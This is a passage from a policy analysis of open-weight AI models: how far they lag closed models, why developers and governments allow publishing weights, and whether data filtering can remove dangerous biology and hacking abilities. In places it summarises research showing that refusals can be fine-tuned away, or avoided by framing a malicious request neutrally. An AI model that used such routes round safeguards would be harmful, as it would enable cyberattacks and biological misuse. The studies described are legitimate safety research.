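AISI tested hacking ability directly by giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best models of February at all four difficulty levels. AISI had previously measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

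AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no defenders.

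CAISI, a US government testing body, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months comes from a separate hacking index, on which GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models.

The most recent measurement comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a researcher who writes about language models. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis to when the open-weight model's weights came out. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,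 came out on 1 December, 175 days after Claude Fable 5 reached its score.

The same comparison shows no steady trend in the lag across releases. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. AISI found that the lag in hacking shrank, while Epoch found that the average lag in general ability rose slightly.

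### Why the figures differ

One reason is that the tests measure different skills. Open-weight models seem closer to the frontier in general ability than in hacking, and AISI's results suggest they are further behind on long attacks than on short tasks. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck in the simulated network because it lacked a particular hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

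But the groups also tested different models, so nobody can say how much of the difference between 64 days and six months comes from the skill tested. Epoch published its October figure almost three weeks before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. AISI's July results don't include Kimi K3 because Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

The measured lag also depends on the end date researchers choose. Raschka gives 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Ergo when counting to 3 December instead of to the day of release. Those figures show how old the abilities of the best open-weight models were on that date, and they grow daily until someone releases a better open-weight model. The figures at release show how long each level of ability was available only from closed models. Epoch's average over several months includes both the days just after a release, when the gap is small, and the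 weeks in which open developers publish nothing new.

Small errors in a score can change the lag by months, because closed models improve in jumps. In Epoch AI's table, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scores 153.5, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.0. K2.6 was therefore five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. If it had scored two points lower, GPT-5 would already have matched it, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, although errors that affect all models alike would partly cancel out.

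The leading closed developers are also months apart from each other. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other on a scale where the frontier advances by 0.55 units a year, a spread of just over four months. An open-weight model that trails the frontier by four months is therefore about as far behind as some closed models.

### What the lag leaves out

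All these measurements start when a closed model becomes available, or at least when outsiders can test it. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. For o3, Epoch AI lists a publication date in December 2024 and a release date in April 2025, a four-month gap that is as long as Epoch's average lag. Every lag in the table would be longer if it were counted from when a company first had the capability, but outsiders can't measure by how much.

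Test scores may also overstate how capable open-weight models are. Ho warns that developers can tune a model to the tests without making it equally useful for real work. If open developers do this more than closed ones, the true lag is longer. AISI, however, probably underestimates open-weight models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

Some abilities of open-weight models are certainly real. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks against six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

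The lag also doesn't show how a developer caught up. The developer may have made its own discoveries, read published research, or trained its model on the outputs of a rival's model, which is called distillation. If distillation explains much of the short lag, better defences against it could lengthen the lag even if the cost of independent training stayed the same.

### Fast followers are mostly rich

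Falling costs can explain only a small part of the short lag, so the lag does not prove premise 3. At the historical rate, a $100 million model still costs about $65 million to match after four months. Even if the compute needed falls tenfold a year, matching it costs about $42 million. Companies that follow within four months must already have had most of the money, chips and staff that the leader had. Their success is therefore weak evidence of what a small laboratory or a criminal group could build.

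A better test of premise 3 is how many developers reach a given level, whether or not they release their weights. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta (with Muse Spark) all reached about 155 points on Epoch's general index between February and April 2026, and all four American companies kept these models closed. One company's secrecy did little to stop other rich companies from reaching the same level, but the public got no weights from any of them.

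How soon the public gets a model's weights depends on which developers publish them. Alibaba, long a major publisher of open-weight models, offered Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service in spring 2026. On Raschka's measure, anyone limited to American open-weight models in early December had abilities that were about six months old, while people using Kimi K3.1 Pro had abilities that were three months old because Moonshot had released its weights.

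The short lag is evidence about developers' current publishing practice. If every developer stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow by a day each day, even as training costs kept falling. The argument that the spread of AI is inherent therefore has to rest on the falling cost, which steadily increases the number of companies that could publish a dangerous model if they chose to.

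## Who decides to publish weights, and whether someone always will

Each year more companies can build a model with a given capability, but the public gets the weights only if one of those companies publishes them. Premise 4 of the argument for inherent spread is that someone will always publish them.

### Why one optimist is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the logic behind this premise. They imagine several people who can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants what is best for the world and takes the step only if it seems likely to do more good than harm, but everyone's estimate is slightly wrong. If the step is harmful, most of them will probably hold back, but it will still happen if one person overestimates the benefits enough to act.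 The larger the group, the more likely it is to include such a person.

One of their examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was doing more harm than good.

If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of releasing its weights, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 10%, this is 27% for three developers and 65% for ten.

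Bostrom and colleagues also show where *p* might come from. Let V be the true value of publishing, which is negative if publication does harm. Each developer estimates it as V + d, where d is a random error, and publishes if the estimate is above zero. Then

p = 1 − F(−V)

where F(x) is the chance that the error is smaller than x. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation). Each developer then has a 16% chance of wrongly publishing. The chance that at least one does so is about 50% for four developers and 82% for ten.

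They suggest that people in this position should be more cautious than their own estimates imply. A developer should ask how good publishing would seem if every other developer had already decided against it, because its own decision matters only in that case. In their worked example, a developer with three peers should publish only if it estimates the benefit to be at least as large as the typical error in such an estimate.

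AI companies differ from the people in this model in ways that mostly support premise 4. They make money from publication, so some may publish a model even if they suspect it will do harm. They also vary in how willing they are to publish, and one committed publisher matters more than many reluctant ones. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance of a release is 65%. If nine have a 1% chance and the tenth has a 90% chance, the average is still about 10%, but the chance of a release is 91%.

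### What a shared veto does to the arithmetic

The formula also assumes independent decisions, but companies copy each other and obey the same laws.

Suppose a government has a 50% chance of allowing publication and can enforce its decision. If it allows publication, each developer has a 10% chance of publishing, so each one's overall chance is 5%. The table compares this with developers who each have a 5% chance and no government that can stop them. In the last column, two governments decide separately, each for half of the developers.

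| Developers | No government veto | One government | Two governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 37% |
| 50 | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

If no government can veto releases, a release becomes nearly certain as the number of developers grows. If all the developers are under one government with a veto, the chance never rises above 50%, however many developers there are. Adding developers under a second government raises the limit to 75%. Falling training costs therefore support premise 4 much more strongly if they bring in developers from new countries than if they add another company in Beijing or California.

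### Why companies give away an expensive product

Many developers publish a model because it helps them sell something else. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud business. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement, and Sharma reports that revenue from Moonshot's paid service has tripled since the release.

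Amazon had a similar reason to publish Ergo on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) says it released the model because customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it with their own data. But Amazon also rents out computers and designs its own chips, and Ergo runs best on those chips, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

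Ergo also could not compete with the best closed models. On Amazon's private set of software engineering tasks, it scored 65.4%, ahead of every other open-weight model tested, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3%. A company that is behind loses less by publishing its weights than the leader would. This makes premise 4 more plausible for capabilities a few months old than for those at the frontier.

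A shortage of chips gives Chinese developers a further reason to publish weights. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). A company with too few chips to both serve its users and train its next model can publish the weights of its current one and let other companies run the model for users.

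Publishing weights also brings fame and trust. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, a director at the company, said its leaders changed their minds after DeepSeek published R1 and became famous for it. Li also said a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API". When the weights are public, a customer who distrusts Z.ai's servers can run the model on American ones.

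Webster, a researcher at Stanford University, writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that cheap open-weight models undercut American companies' prices, and that publishing weights helps start-ups attract investors and staff.

Z.ai's change of policy shows that one release can make others more likely. A decision to withhold a model could also influence other developers, since Z.ai might have kept its own models closed if DeepSeek had not released R1.

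### Why some developers stop or wait

The same commercial reasoning leads other companies to keep their models closed. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does not publish its Doubao models. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its own service. Webster thinks the most likely explanation is that Alibaba, unlike the start-ups, has plenty of computers to serve customers and has other cloud services to sell them.

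Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of a dispute inside Alibaba in January, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about revenue. With Qwen 3.8, Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models, but followed Moonshot in asking outside hosts for a share of their revenue. Alibaba can therefore charge for a published model, at least when the customer is a large business that obeys the licence.

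Safety concerns have so far led Chinese developers to delay publication or change the model, but not to cancel a release. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that during the final stage of training, "cyber capability developed faster than we expected." GLM-5.3's scores on tests of exploiting flaws were more than double those of GLM-5.2, which was built on the same base model.

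Z.ai spent two weeks testing GLM-5.3 with selected security partners, then published it under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting flaws. The two weeks gave some defenders a head start, but after that anyone could download the weights.

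Moonshot took a different precaution in October. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data before publishing the weights.

### Beijing can stop releases and has chosen not to

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights on 27 July. The day after the launch, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised the Chinese government still let companies release such a capable model with open weights. Webster argues that the government could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means. Its officials must therefore have considered the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

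Webster offers several explanations for why Beijing allows open-weight releases. Open-weight models bring China prestige and foreign customers. Officials probably don't fear that dissidents will use them, because people in China have to identify themselves several times to reach a large audience online. American models are also about six months ahead, so any new danger will probably appear in the United States first, giving Beijing time to block the next Chinese release.

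An engineer at Z.ai gave Cheung and Wang another reason, which is that few people have enough computers to run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China. The United States does have enough, the engineer said, but it already has better models.

These reasons for allowing publication apply now, but several will weaken as models improve and become cheaper to run. Webster thinks officials would step in if they saw a security risk that outweighed the benefits and that they could not reduce. They might do so if a model could help criminals attack Chinese infrastructure, or if there were proof that a model could help someone develop a new pathogen. Even then, they might order developers to remove the dangerous knowledge instead of banning the release.

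Chinese legal scholars have proposed rules that depend on how sensitive a model is. At a meeting convened by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested that developers of basic models only have to file a notice. Frontier models would face export controls and a security assessment, and models that bear on national security would generally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants to ban the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. If applied strictly, Huang's rule might have kept GLM-5.3 closed.

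Chinese officials were also considering limits. In July, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

### The draft export controls of October 2026

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of exports that are banned or need a licence. Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reports that 23 of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. One stated reason for the proposal was the "improper proliferation" of technology.

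China's draft export controls would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive state data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict those of technology for discovering software flaws.

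The controls would not apply to hosted access, so a foreign customer could still use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, even if the model contained restricted technology. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the rules cover deploying such a model abroad. Beijing thus distinguishes using a model from holding its weights, which is also the distinction between adoption and proliferation.

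The draft would exempt technology that is already public and automatically license new open-weight releases, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). On 22 October, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration required to publish models openly and license them abroad.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model on 23 October, one week after the draft, and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they were on Hugging Face. The draft therefore did not stop a Chinese company from publishing what was then the most capable open-weight model.

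Public comment on the draft ended on 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. But companies have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad since the day the draft came out. Registration matters because it can give a government advance notice of a release and a way to make approval harder to get later. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open weights. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, a 2026 column in The Straits Times, argues that Beijing is allowing the releases while making clear that it could stop them, which fits events so far a little better.

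### Washington's debate over a ban

The American debate has mostly been about Chinese models rather than about publishing weights in general. After Moonshot published K3, the Trump administration considered putting the company on the Entity List, which restricts what foreign companies can buy from the United States. Sharma reports that the administration also considered making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and that the Treasury secretary said sanctions were possible.

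American technology companies replied with a joint letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). More than 230 companies and organisations signed it, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The letter concedes that nobody can control weights after publication and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues against prohibition and "premature restrictions". Many of the signatories would profit from open-weight models because they sell chips, rent out computers or build products on other companies' models. That doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it shows that many powerful businesses would fight a ban.

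*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the U.S. government had not put any Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List or passed a general ban. Congress had instead limited what public agencies could buy, for example by ordering the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

A wider ban would face legal obstacles. Cheung and Wang write that the United States has no legal tool for controlling published weights. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading would be lawful.

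The US Constitution's protection of free speech may also limit Congress's power to restrict the publication of weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections in case they do. MIT Press relied on the legal protection of books when it printed the source code of PGP in the 1990s, and a developer could try something similar with weights. But a court might treat weights differently, because people can read source code, while even experts learn little from reading billions of numbers.

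In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work if they apply at the right points. A rule that applies before weights are published is much more likely to work than one that tries to keep Americans away from files already on servers all over the world. But an American law of that kind would bind Amazon and Meta and not Moonshot, which is based in China.

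### What publication is good for

A government that forbids publishing weights gives up benefits, the most obvious of which is competition. Any company with enough chips can host a published model, so hosts compete on price and service. Developers compete too. Amazon, for example, advertises Ergo as about 10% cheaper per task than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Publication also allows wider scrutiny. The industry letter points out that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. A developer could give researchers access to its weights without publishing them, but it would then choose who scrutinizes its model.

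The strongest argument for publishing weights is independence from a few companies, especially outside the United States and China. A hospital, bank or ministry that holds the weights can run the model without sending its data abroad, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Developers in Southeast Asia have built regional models on both American and Chinese models to avoid depending on either country.

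Sharma warns that this independence is only partial. In 2025, the Malaysian government announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. A country also needs the next model to keep up, and only the developer can decide whether to publish it. Even so, a country that has last year's weights can keep using them, while a customer of a closed service may lose access entirely.

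Most of these benefits don't require developers to publish every model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends releasing models in tiers according to their risk, and a hospital that wants to summarise patient records doesn't need a model that can hack into power stations. Governments would therefore find it easier to justify vetoing a few models than banning open weights in general. But the same model may be able to do both tasks, and defenders also want the skills that make it dangerous.

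### How many would have to agree

Premise 4 fails only if every developer able to reach a dangerous capability keeps its model closed, by choice or because its government requires it. At the moment this depends mainly on the Chinese and US governments. In Amazon's comparison of open-weight models on DeepSWE, a programming test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9%, Amazon's own Ergo 74.2% and GLM-5.3 69.5%. China could have stopped the releases of Kimi and GLM, and the US could try to pass a law against releases like Ergo. The leading closed developers are also in these two countries.

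An agreement would need more governments as the capability gets cheaper. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored 59.1% on the same test, almost level with Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best Opus model of the previous generation. France would therefore soon have to join an agreement that began with China and the United States, and the United Arab Emirates, home of the K2-Horizon models, might be next. If each government independently had an 80% chance of getting its developers to comply, the chance that all would succeed would be 64% with two governments, 41% with four and 17% with eight.

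Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse works in reverse for treaties, because one country that misjudges a good treaty can keep it from taking effect. The two problems combine for open weights, since a government that refuses to join a treaty also leaves its own developers free to publish.

An agreement would also have to last. If it had a 10% chance of breaking down each year, it would survive ten years only about a third of the time. Other countries would notice a public release within hours, so cheating would be easier to detect than in most arms control treaties. But they could not reverse a release, so they would have to deter it with the threat of punishment. A government could also blame a deliberate release on thieves.

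A general ban on open weights would hurt China more than the United States, because China uses them to make up for its shortage of chips and to win foreign users. Washington's proposals so far would restrict Chinese models while letting American companies keep publishing theirs, which gives Beijing little reason to agree.

Agreement on a narrow set of dangerous capabilities looks more likely. Neither government wants criminals to be able to attack its power grid, so each has a reason to forbid the release of a model that would help them do so, even if the other doesn't. In September the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A serious attack with an open-weight model might persuade both governments to forbid such releases at the same time, although by then that model's weights would already be public.

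Premise 4 is therefore a good forecast while both governments keep their present policies, particularly for capabilities a few months behind the frontier. It doesn't follow from the nature of the technology, because the two governments could make it false for the most capable models now, though more governments would have to join them every few years. The governments would also need to recognise a dangerous model before its developer published it. Z.ai noticed GLM-5.3's hacking skills in time to delay the release, even though they had developed faster than it expected. Another developer might not run the tests, or might misjudge the results.

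## Whether dangerous abilities can be left out of a released model

Governments would have much less reason to stop a release if the developer could first remove the model's dangerous abilities. Premise 5 of the argument for inherent spread is that nobody can do this, because a model's dangerous abilities depend on its useful ones.

### The almost-general-purpose computer

A similar argument came up in 2002, when some people in Washington saw ordinary computers as a threat to copyright. In *The Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote that a designer has only two choices, with "no in-between." The designer can build a general-purpose computer, which can do everything that any other computer can do, or a special-purpose device, which can do only a tiny fraction of that.

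Felten admitted that he didn't know how to explain this to people without technical training. One reason a designer can't remove only the ability to copy is that a general-purpose computer does all its work with a few basic operations, such as reading, comparing and storing numbers. Copying a song takes the same operations as saving a letter, so removing them to prevent copying would also stop the machine from saving letters.

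Machine unlearning covers methods meant to make a model lose particular information or stop producing it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) apply Felten's argument to generative models. They warn policymakers not to expect a model that can do "everything but X", noting that a toaster can't design a bioweapon but also can't do much besides make toast.

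One of their reasons is that models combine what they learn. High school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and a developer can hardly remove all high school chemistry from the training data. Removing specific items may not work either. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on openly licensed pictures, but it can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures were people's own photographs of the character. The user can also supply what the model lacks. Someone who already has instructions for making a poison may need help with only one step, and the explanation of that step may be harmless in itself.

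This argument is convincing against any guarantee that a model will never help with a particular task, but much weaker as a case that removing dangerous abilities is pointless. According to a 2002 follow-up post from Princeton CITP, Seth Finkelstein, one of Felten's readers, objected that a government can regulate speech or a program by making it extremely difficult.

The comparison with computers also overlooks the difference between being able to learn a subject and already knowing it. A general-purpose computer can run any program, but it doesn't come with every program installed. Similarly, a model may be able to learn virology without having learned any. Someone would then have to teach the model virology, so leaving the subject out is worthwhile if few people can do that.

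### Refusing and not knowing

Kyle O'Brien, a researcher at the non-profit group EleutherAI, points out that training a model to refuse certain requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights. Anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. If the model never learned the dangerous material, it may have nothing to reveal once the refusals are gone.

Attempts to remove knowledge from a finished model have mostly failed too. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo the effects of existing methods. They therefore tried to prevent their models from learning the dangerous material.

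### Leaving biology out of the training data

The team trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For all but one, the team first removed documents related to biological weapons. A program searched every document for terms taken from about 24,000 documents on such subjects, and the strictest filter dropped any document that contained at least two of these terms. It removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small language model to put harmless documents back, and still added less than 1% to the compute needed for training.

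Measuring whether the models lacked this knowledge was tricky, because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test. The team dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone, and ran a version that didn't show the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

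The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the rival methods.

Supplying the facts in the prompt worked much better. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the summary. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a finished model's handling of the subject prevented this. But no combination of safeguards worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the summary.

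O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could use it without the model. That is true of an expert, but a beginner may need the paper explained, which is the kind of help Bogen and colleagues worry about.

Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for behaviour. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better when an ability depends on precise knowledge, since a model can't describe a laboratory method it has never learned but can be abusive without knowing any particular fact.

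### What it costs to put the knowledge back

When the University of Oxford (2025) announced the study, co-author Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training, a claim that now looks too strong. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone who has suitable training data and knows how to use it could reverse the filter with less than $100 of computing time.

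Data may be a bigger obstacle than training. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not a lot of training, but point out that the documents and test questions they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce. Those documents were fairly harmless, and dangerous ones could be much harder to put together.

In their own experiment, Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models, which learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text, and left out the proteins of viruses. The largest model, with 3 billion weights, became clearly worse at predicting viral proteins and the effects of mutations in them, with almost no change for other proteins. The filter had more effect on large models than on small ones. But the missing proteins were easy to get from a public database, and restoring the largest model's performance took about $80 of computing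 time.

Two other studies from 2026 used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. A model can learn from scattered phrases, as OpenAI's GPT-2 did when it picked up some French from quotations on English web pages. Rathi and Radford's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The model trained without the medical words and phrases scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than normal in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

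Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained their models against the unwanted subject. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one reversed step on medical documents, which made the actual next word less likely. For a model with about a billion weights, recovering the unfiltered model's accuracy on medical text then took 2.1 million tokens of retraining. This was 20 times as much as after filtering alone, but only 0.01% of the tokens used in the model's original training.

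These repairs are easy enough to matter because only one person has to make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that people already publish versions of open-weight models that no longer refuse anything. If a biologist with the right data restored a filtered model's knowledge and posted the result, anyone could download it. Filtering therefore protects best when the missing information is secret or takes expertise to assemble.

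Nobody knows how well these methods work on the most capable models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the largest model in these experiments. The results so far suggest that bigger models lose more from filtering, but they may also be better at working out the missing facts from what remains. Filtering also requires finding the dangerous text, and *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) identifies accurate labelling of huge data collections as the method's main difficulty. It discusses an alternative in which the developer steers dangerous knowledge into a separate part of the model during training and can delete that part before release.

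### Judging a model by what others could make of it

Testing whether a model refuses harmful requests reveals little about the risk of releasing its weights, since other people can then modify the model. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tried to find out how dangerous the larger one could become. They imagined an attacker who couldn't build such a model from scratch but could spend a million dollars or more modifying it. They used OpenAI's own training methods to make the model as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

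OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions that the company wanted to answer. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level of risk OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was whether the release would add much to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models.

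The modified gpt-oss model improved considerably in biology, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it could search the web. It still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. On that one, it was a single point ahead. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points above DeepSeek's R1. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

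In hacking, the extra training hardly helped. The modified model did worse than o3 and, like o3, couldn't complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with security, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early on approaches that were going well. OpenAI published the weights after concluding that the model did not reach High in either field and that its release would add only a little to the biological risk.

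OpenAI's gpt-oss provides limited evidence against filtering. OpenAI removed some hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved several other biology collections, yet gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. Halving is much milder than removal, though, since a fact that appeared in 20 documents will still appear in about ten.

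OpenAI's method is still a good way to judge a release, but its conclusion about hacking no longer holds for the best open-weight models. In 2025, gpt-oss failed every simulated network attack it tried without hints. A year later, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox, and Axios described it as nearly as good at hacking as American models. The weaknesses that limited gpt-oss were general ones that any company selling AI agents has a commercial reason to fix.

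The answer for biology is less clear. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system from July 2025, as High in biology as a precaution. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, close in overall ability to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. Unless GLM-5.2 is unusually weak in biology, a capable attacker could plausibly bring it to the level OpenAI calls High.

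OpenAI's second question also gets easier to pass with every release. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, the next developer can truthfully claim that a similar model adds little. Wallace and colleagues had warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to a dangerous level even if no single release looked like a big step.

### What CAISI found in the Chinese models

GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on how the user presents a task. CAISI gave the model 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. It refused none of ten other tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack but had no openly malicious purpose.

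GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so these results don't show how useful the model's help would be.

CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse because it only tried different prompts and did not modify the model. For an open-weight model, the refusals mainly stop people who don't try to modify it or who use it through a company that keeps the safeguards in place.

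Limited ability held Kimi K3 back. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute gave it 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the browser run any code the attacker chose, while the best closed models, with their safeguards switched off, averaged 20 successes, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That was reassuring in July, but Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only a few weeks later, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

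### Why hacking is harder to leave out than virology

To exploit a flaw, a model has to read a program, work out where it goes wrong, write code and test it. A programmer fixing the same flaw does nearly the same things. CAISI's scores for four models are consistent with this overlap.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
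| Building attacks from known flaws | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

The models rank in the same order on rewriting programs and on building attacks, and in nearly the same order on the puzzles. Their science scores are almost equal, so those scores are little help in predicting which model is the better hacker. Four models are too few to prove a connection, but GLM-5.3 is further evidence of one, because its hacking skill jumped during the final stage of training with no change to the base model. This suggests that the model improved through practice at solving problems, not through training on more text about hacking.

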